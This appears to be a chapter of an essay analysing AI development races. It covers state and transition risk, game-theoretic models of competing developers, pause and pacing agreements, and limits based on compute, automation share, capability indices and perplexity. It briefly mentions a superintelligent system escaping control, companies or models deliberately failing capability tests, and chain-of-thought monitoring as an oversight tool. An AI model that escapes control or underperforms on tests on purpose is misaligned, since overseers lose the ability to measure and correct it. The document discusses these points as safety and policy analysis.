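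### The argument that faster progress is safer

In Dewey's model, risk depends on the number of projects, but some risks depend on how long a dangerous situation lasts. A world with nuclear weapons runs some risk of nuclear war every year, even if no one invents anything new. Economists call this state risk. Transition risk comes from developing a new technology. If the danger lies in passing through the stage at which AI takes over AI research, a company that waits ten years may still face the same danger.

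In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk. Their simplest model has only state risk, meaning that the risk per year depends on the level of technology. The total risk from any stage is the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years spent there, so a society that moves through it twice as fast incurs half the risk. Faster progress also brings safety sooner if technology eventually reduces the yearly risk towards zero; otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping permanently also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to one if it never falls.

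Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to give up more for safety. Risk therefore rises and later falls as a society develops, as pollution has in some countries. In a simulation with a current risk of 0.1% a year, they put the chance of long-term survival at about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

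For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on a number they call ζ (zeta). If the risk per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ, and the time spent in each stage is inversely proportional to speed, the total risk is proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Before any change in safety policy, doubling the speed has these effects:

- If ζ is 0.5, the total risk falls by about 29%.
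- If ζ is 1, the total risk stays the same. This is like a game of Russian roulette in which the player pulls the trigger a fixed number of times, quickly or slowly.
- If ζ is 2, the total risk doubles.

An intelligence explosion could well have a ζ above 1. Some safety work takes a fixed amount of time, such as watching how a system behaves over several months. If a new generation of AI arrives every few weeks, developers will have to skip that work or finish it after the next generation is running.

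In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and could easily be high. But they accept, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that faster growth increases transition risk when the risk per year rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. In that case, the safest speed has an upper limit, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

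### Why the argument may not fit AI

The result for state risk applies when progress speeds up everything relevant to safety by the same amount. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, by contrast, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. Accelerating the technology can then reduce a positive chance of long-term survival to zero. An intelligence explosion might be similarly uneven, since AI could improve AI software within weeks while governments still needed years to negotiate a treaty.

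Safety research might also speed up less than other AI research. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader cites Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If so, millions of automated researchers would widen the gap between the two. But this depends on what safety research turns out to require, and AI that is good at running experiments could help with safety research too.

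The argument from wealth also assumes that somebody chooses the best policy for society. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion. Competition among developers could plausibly cause such a failure, because each may underinvest in safety even when all of them would prefer a safer industry. Extra wealth may then not improve safety much until an agreement or a government changes the developers' incentives.

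*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about growth in a world run by transformative AI. If the AI does nothing to reduce existential risk, and the risk builds up as the economy grows, faster growth makes extinction more likely in any given year. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the planner in this model tolerates very little extinction risk, which makes a gamble on AI unattractive. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the same condition makes growth protective, and long-term survival is possible only if it holds.

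Even on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own figures, a ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by only about 1.011, so an additional AI risk of 1.1% caused by hurrying would cancel the gain. Many people who worry about an intelligence explosion put the risk well above that.

### What waiting costs

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI gives researchers time to make it safe, but also leaves the world without an AI that could protect it from engineered diseases or other advanced technologies. Delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks combined.

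Suppose that launching a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that each year of safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. If other dangers add 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is about 29 years from now, but if they add 1%, it is about eight. If safety research makes no progress, waiting only adds risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts ordinary deaths, about 170,000 a day. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If it would extend remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit is 33%.

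Those figures compare launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is typically a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. He often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction is a far greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce the risk.

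The value of a delay also depends on what continues during it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists as one factor a hardware overhang, a stock of chips that developers could suddenly put to use. If developers stopped training more capable models for two years but computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year, they would resume with about 11 times as much capacity. Progress could then be much more abrupt than if they had not paused.

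## What kind of game competing developers are in

Premise 3 of Dewey's argument is that each developer has reason to continue if the others do. A developer with a single rival faces four possible outcomes: both hold back, the developer races alone, both race, or the developer holds back alone while its rival races. Premise 3 is true if the developer would rather race alongside its rival than hold back alone. The prospects for an agreement also depend on how the developer ranks the other two outcomes, because a developer that prefers racing alone to joint restraint has a reason to cheat.

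### Three rankings and what would solve each

Three rankings matter most here, and each gives a different game.

| Game | Outcomes from best to worst | Best choice | What would solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both hold back, both race, hold back alone | Race, whatever the rival does | Changed payoffs |
| Assurance game | Both hold back, race alone, both race, hold back alone | Do the same as the rival | Changed beliefs about the rival |
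| Chicken | Race alone, both hold back, hold back alone, both race | Do the opposite of the rival | Agreement on who yields |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, express the case for racing, which they reject, as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) In their version, a developer that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both held back. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own. A fine of 1.5 for racing would lower the payoffs for racing from 4 to 2.5 and from 2 to 0.5, so each developer would hold back if it expected the other to. A fine above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the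 rival did.

In an assurance game, neither side gains by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps. Each side races only because it fears the other will. Good evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough to prevent a race, without any fine for cheating.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a developer gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if it alone holds back, and 0 if both race. Racing is then the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, so the more a developer trusts its rival to give way, the more it gains by racing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) generally advises building trust but makes an exception for such games. The developers would need to settle who gives way, perhaps by taking turns or by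 compensating the one that does. Premise 3 is false in chicken, since a developer facing a determined rival does better to yield. Disaster can still follow if each expects the other to yield first.

The same companies can be in different games over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in such situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. Companies might therefore agree fairly easily on a safety test but still be unable to agree on a limit to how fast they advance capabilities.

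Company leaders' public statements are consistent with more than one game. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer joint restraint to a race. The two games differ in whether a company would still pause if it could win by cheating, which the interviewer did not ask Hassabis.

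### How much trust restraint takes

Suppose a developer in an assurance game values both developers holding back at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. Let *p* be the probability that its rival holds back. The expected value of holding back is 4*p*, and that of racing is 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back therefore has the higher expected value if *p* is above 50%.

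Now suppose that holding back alone is worth −2, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser. Holding back is then worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, and *p* has to be above 75% for it to be the better choice. The developer values joint restraint as much as before, but a 60% chance that the rival will cooperate is no longer enough.

In general, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is at least *B*/(*A* + *B*). *A* is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back, and *B* is what it loses by holding back when its rival races. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, use the same comparison to identify five factors that make cooperation easier. The examples below start from payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

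| Factor | Meaning | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each side is more confident that the other will cooperate | *p* rises from 40% to 60% | Still 50%, but the developer now has it |
| Shared upside | Joint restraint is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone does less harm | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings less gain | 3 becomes 2 | 33% |
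| Shared downside | A race between both is worse for both | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

Laws and customers can change several of these payoffs at once. A company that has to pay for the harm its product does gains less from rushing it out, and Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety. A close contest makes cooperation harder, because a small lapse in restraint can decide who wins. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it.

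Askell and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean that companies keep spending an acceptable amount on safety while competing on everything else. Holding back from an intelligence explosion would require companies to give up far more, so the payoffs would probably be less favourable.

Cooperation is also easier when the parties meet repeatedly. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a developer that cheats gains 1 in the current round. If its rival responds by racing in every later round, the developer loses 1 in each of them. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if there is at least an even chance after each round that another will follow. An intelligence explosion could weaken this incentive to cooperate, because the winner of one round might be able to end the competition. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game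 the companies play only once.

### How the cost of catastrophe changes the ranking

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. The kind of game the states are in depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, how far apart they are, how much the loser suffers, and how uncertain they are about what superintelligence requires.

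In a simplified version, two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, and the loser gets nothing. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning the prize safely later. If only one races, it wins. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whether one or both race, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both states equally.

| Cost of catastrophe (prize = 1) | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
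|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.45 | Assurance, 81% confidence needed |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.65 | −1.08 | −1.50 | Assurance, 27% confidence needed |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 2.3 times the value of winning the race. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be only as bad as losing the race is in the first game, while someone who expects it to kill everyone is probably in the second.

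But when the rival is racing, racing beats holding back by about 0.43 in every row. The catastrophe is equally likely either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, builds a model on this effect. Two states choose when to deploy AGI, and the one that comes second gets almost nothing but suffers equally if the leader's system causes a catastrophe. Both therefore deploy early, even when each expects to end up worse off. Another version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finds that this happens under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophe would be worse. Tan also concludes that smaller accidents would not deter the states. They would wait only if second place became worth something or each had to bear more of the harm from its own failures.

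Tan's result explains why a state would race against a rival it cannot stop. It is weaker evidence about two states that can each see the other holding back, because the harm from catastrophe then does not cancel out. In the table, that harm makes joint restraint better than racing alone.

The expected harm from a catastrophe also doesn't cancel out if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose a state racing alone faces a 5% risk, but two states hurrying to beat each other face 30%. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as the prize is good, racing alone is worth 0.80, joint restraint 0.50, holding back alone −0.15, and a race between both −0.55. This is a game of chicken, so premise 3 fails. The premise is strongest if the technology is equally dangerous however many states pursue it, and it weakens as more of the danger comes from haste.

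*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race is an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. The paper accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states care most about their own survival. If so, it argues, the race is dangerous even for the likely winner. A rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat every army would be a disaster if it escaped control. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

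They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. The printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but that contradicts the text and would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state does. If the 2 goes to the state that races, a state does better by holding back as long as it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

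Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples suggests a much higher figure. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build the technology if the United States does not, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. An assurance game can thus be almost as hard to solve as a prisoner's dilemma.

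Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing would be dangerous for everybody, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they point out that when a state starts racing, its opponent becomes more likely to race too. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun. That view is harder to maintain now that Anthropic refuses to commit unilaterally to the safety measures it recommends for the industry.

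Roussel and colleagues find that when one state is well ahead, another possible result is that the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the follower races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because a sprint might fail.

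Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from a catastrophe is rising, which would move states towards restraint. Their evidence includes petitions by researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. Neither shows how much the American and Chinese governments would give up to avoid a catastrophe. Two members of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

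### Racing with more or less care

A developer that decides to race can still choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* measures enmity, and when it equals 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

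Suppose no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the extra risk of disaster in those cases lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*ne*).

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If both were completely careful, their average payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But each would then gain by being slightly less careful, so they are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma over safety.

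The formulas Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case, and having fewer teams usually does too. More teams can be safer, however, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

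Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Knowing every team's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the circumstances. For example, with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's.

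In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a number for decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Greater decisiveness usually means more danger, because cutting corners on safety then improves a state's chance of winning by more.

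In this model, openness about capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut corners on safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high, which in their main example means above about 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping to persuade the Americans that they were too far behind to compete. But the United States could not see how many missiles the Soviets had, believed it was behind, and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. These cases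 fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are a weak test of it.

An intelligence explosion could make AI development highly decisive, because a small lead might grow into a very large one. Publishing exactly how far along each company is might then encourage them to cut corners. But a developer in an assurance game needs to know whether a rival has stopped before it will hold back.

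### Stopping when the rival can see it

Developers can watch each other and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to stop advancing their technology for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the most capable technology carries a risk of a disaster that ends all profits, and the risk disappears once both firms have stopped.

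If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop before the technology passes a certain limit. A firm that reaches the limit knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, each would rather stop second. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the risk of disaster continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone.

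Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is rational:

- **Low trust.** In every equilibrium, both firms race until disaster strikes.
- **Medium trust.** There is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop immediately and another in which nobody ever stops.
- **High trust.** Rational firms can still stop immediately, and never stopping is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 25% if the odds that a rival is rational are twice the threshold for this zone, and at most 1% if they are ten times the threshold.

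Faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm before it does good. In one example, racing leads to disaster after one period on average, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the firms are in the medium zone and can stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race to disaster, because the delay is short enough to tempt each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, but too long for stopping first to be worthwhile. If the news arrives in less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms are in the high-trust zone.

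The 8% is so low because the example makes racing almost suicidal, so it is a poor guide to how much trust real companies need. But the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could make an agreement less stable (see "Verification and the time left to respond to cheating").

In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and resume development. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

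Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The result depends on the effective risk of racing, which is roughly an average rate of disaster per period:

- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
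- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If safety advances nine-tenths as fast as a racing firm, the two limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier to sustain, because firms give up less progress by waiting for safety to advance.

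Premise 3 fails above the upper limit, even though these firms care only about their own profits. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how far safety has advanced and how quickly the risk rises beyond that point, neither of which real developers know. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

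### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players, but several companies are competing to build the most capable AI, and a level of trust that would be ample between two companies could be too low among five. Suppose a developer will hold back only if it is at least 50% confident that all four of its rivals will too. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be about 84% likely to hold back. If the developer needs 75% confidence, each has to be about 93% likely to.

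The number of players matters less if each can clearly see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh note that their result for instant monitoring extends to any number of firms. A firm that stops at the limit knows the others will see it stop. Each remaining firm is in the same position, down to the last one, which also prefers to stop.

Rivals also matter less the further behind they are. If a laboratory is a year behind, the leaders can pause for some months without its cooperation and still keep first place. For a longer pause, they would need its cooperation or some way to stop it. The leaders' four-month lead over open-weight models would allow only a short pause, unless the developers of those models slowed down too.

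Governments can reduce the number of players. A national law changes the payoffs for every company in the country, so none has to trust its domestic rivals to hold back voluntarily. That leaves a game between states, in which a state could make racing less attractive by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres (see "Agreement among states").

### Disagreement about the danger

The players in these models usually agree on how dangerous the technology is. If instead one developer thinks the loss from a catastrophe would be three times the value of the prize, and the other thinks the two are equal, the earlier table puts the first in an assurance game and the second in a prisoner's dilemma. The second will race whatever the first does. The first knows this and races too, although it would have kept an agreement if it had expected the second to do the same.

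More trust would not help here, because the worried developer is right to expect its rival to race. Someone would have to persuade the unworried developer that the danger is greater than it thinks, or penalise it for racing. For this reason, Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about risk, which is difficult when the best evidence is inside the companies. Developers who are equally well informed can also make different errors, which leads to the unilateralist's curse (see "How risk adds up across many developers").

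Developers may also disagree about which of them is the most careful. Tan describes "benevolent preemption", in which each developer races because it thinks its rivals are less careful. He interprets public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI this way. If they do believe this, fear of catastrophe can give them a reason to race.

Suppose each developer thinks the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it wins the race and 30% if its rival does. If a catastrophe would cost ten times the prize, the confidence each needs that the other will hold back before doing so itself rises from 27% to about 51%. With these beliefs, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for racing when the rival is racing. Both developers can act on the belief that they are the more careful one, though at most one can be right. An independent comparison of their safety practices could weaken this motive for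 racing, at least for the developer that came out worse.

### Leaders whose interests differ from their firms'

The models treat each company or state as a single player with a single set of preferences. Askell and colleagues usually assume that companies care only about profit, but they regard this as a worst case, because the people who run and staff companies also care about what their products do, which usually makes the companies more careful. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven could be self-fulfilling.

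A company can lose no more than it is worth, so its shareholders have too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do far more damage to society. Its chief executive would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a reason to be more careful than the shareholders want. But the chief executive might also gain fame or political power from being first, and might value those more than the shareholders do. Even a leader who wants to slow down may be unable to if the board or investors can appoint a replacement who won't.

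States have a similar problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence could give the people who control it enormous power over their own country. Joint restraint might be best for the country even though racing alone is best for its leaders. The country would then be in an assurance game, but its leaders would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that the rival is holding back would not be enough to keep the leaders from racing. They would also need to expect a personal penalty for cheating, such as removal from office or prosecution.

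## What an agreement could limit

Developers who would all rather hold back still have to agree on which activities to limit. If one company thinks an agreement forbids training bigger models and another thinks it forbids using AI to do research, each can follow the agreement as it understands it and still seem to the other to be cheating. In an assurance game, that misunderstanding could restart the race.

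### Pacing, pause and halt

An agreement could require any of three kinds of restraint:

- **Pacing** slows the rate of capability progress without stopping it.
- **A pause** stops capability progress temporarily, while safety research continues.
- **A halt** stops capability progress with no fixed end, and developers may resume only if they meet stated conditions.

A pause and a halt differ most if safety research fails. Developers can resume after a two-year pause even if no one has learned how to control the next model, whereas under a halt, whoever wants to resume must first provide evidence that the model can be controlled.

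In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to pace AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he expects great benefits from it. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) had also hoped for an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed".

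The same rule can halt development or leave it uninterrupted, depending on what developers achieve first. Suppose they may advance to a certain capability but no further until they can monitor their models reliably. They must halt if they reach that capability before they have reliable monitoring, but otherwise the rule never stops them.

### Four tests for a limit

A good limit would pass four tests:

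1. It tracks the danger, so models below the limit are much safer than models above it.
2. Outsiders can measure it.
3. It is hard to game, meaning that a developer cannot obey the letter of it and gain the dangerous capability anyway.
4. It does not favour one rival over another.

The first two tests often conflict. How much AI speeds up a company's research is closely tied to the danger, but the evidence is inside the company. Outsiders can photograph a data centre from space, but they can learn little from the photograph about the models inside.

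### Why a crude line may hold better

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they cannot talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he describes asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a time or place. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. Schelling called such answers focal points.

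He used the same idea to explain how wars stay limited. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although a small one could do less damage than a large conventional raid. A rule that allowed nuclear weapons up to a certain size would correspond more closely to the damage they do, but an enemy might misjudge the size of an explosion, and a state that had gone slightly over the limit would have no obvious place to stop.

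A rule that AI may do at most 40% of a company's research would have similar problems. Outsiders could hardly tell 40% from 45%, and the difference would seem too small to justify ending an agreement. A rule that a person must approve every training run is cruder, but a breach of it is unmistakable. However, a person could still approve runs that AI had designed from start to finish. A crude limit is easier to maintain than a precise one, but it is useful only if it stops developers before their work becomes dangerous.

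### Limits on computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Of the things an agreement could limit, it is the easiest for outsiders to estimate, because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity.

Training compute is a worse guide to danger than many people assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A round limit of 10^26 FLOP would have permitted all of these models, including ones that advanced the frontier. The Horinger data centre in China, with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, could perform 10^26 FLOP in roughly five weeks if the chips ran at 40% of their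 theoretical speed.

Developers could also get around the limit by training a small model on a larger model's answers, which would give the small model skills that would otherwise take more compute to train. A limit near today's level would also raise questions of fairness, because it would bind the American leaders first, let their followers catch up, and favor whichever company had the most efficient methods.

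An agreement could instead limit the share of its compute that a developer spends on capability research, as opposed to safety research and serving customers. This would target the loop of AI improving AI more directly, but the compute used for capability research could still grow as the developer's total compute grew. If a company cut the share from 40% to 20% while its total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, it would have as much compute for capability research as before within about seven months.

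To enforce a cap on the share of compute used for research, an inspector would have to know what each job was for, because the same chip can serve customers and run experiments. Some jobs have two purposes, as when a method for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. Applying the same percentage cap to every developer would also favour the largest. A developer with 7% of the leader's compute could devote all of it to research and still have only about a third of the research compute that the leader would have under a 20% cap.

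### Limits on automation and capability

The extent to which AI has automated research is the measure closest to the definition of an intelligence explosion, but companies describe it loosely. Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. Anthropic's figure of 26% is more exact, but it depends on what counts as a piece of work and what counts as high-level supervision.

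AI's measured share of the work depends heavily on the unit used. Suppose AI completes 90 of a laboratory's 100 tasks, each of which would have taken a person ten minutes, and people do the other ten, which take two hours each. AI has done 90% of the tasks but only 43% of the work measured in hours. A company near its limit could choose whichever unit gave the lower share, or have employees sign off on work they had barely read.

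Small measurement errors also matter more as automation advances. Automating 26% of research would make it at most 1.35 times as fast, even if the automated part took no time. Going from 90% to 95% automation would raise the maximum from 10 times to 20 times. A measurement accurate only to within five percentage points would therefore be adequate today but poor at high levels of automation, when inspectors would need it most.

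A limit could apply to what models can do, whoever or whatever built them. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are unsuitable because they stop being useful as models improve. On MMLU, a popular multi-subject exam, OpenAI's models went from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

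*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks. Its method scores each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, estimating both from how the models perform on each test. When old benchmarks become too easy, harder ones can replace them while the scale stays the same. Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

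A limit on this index would track capability much better, but it would still be imprecise. OpenAI's o3 scored 147, with a 90% range from 145.3 to 148.5. That range covers nearly three months of progress at the recent rate, so rivals could argue for about that long over whether o3 had crossed a limit of 147. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

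A limit would also make companies want low test scores instead of high ones, and it is easy to fail a test on purpose. Testing a finished model would also come too late, because the company would already have the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, which developers can track while a model is still in training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. It gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

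Lower loss and perplexity are better. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens. If it always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that much of modern AI consists of ways to use the results of a single process, which he describes as training a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a computer can store a token in fewer bits if a model assigned it a higher probability. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

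### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of text that was not in their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68.

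Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. One such tool would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki did not propose a number for the first limit.

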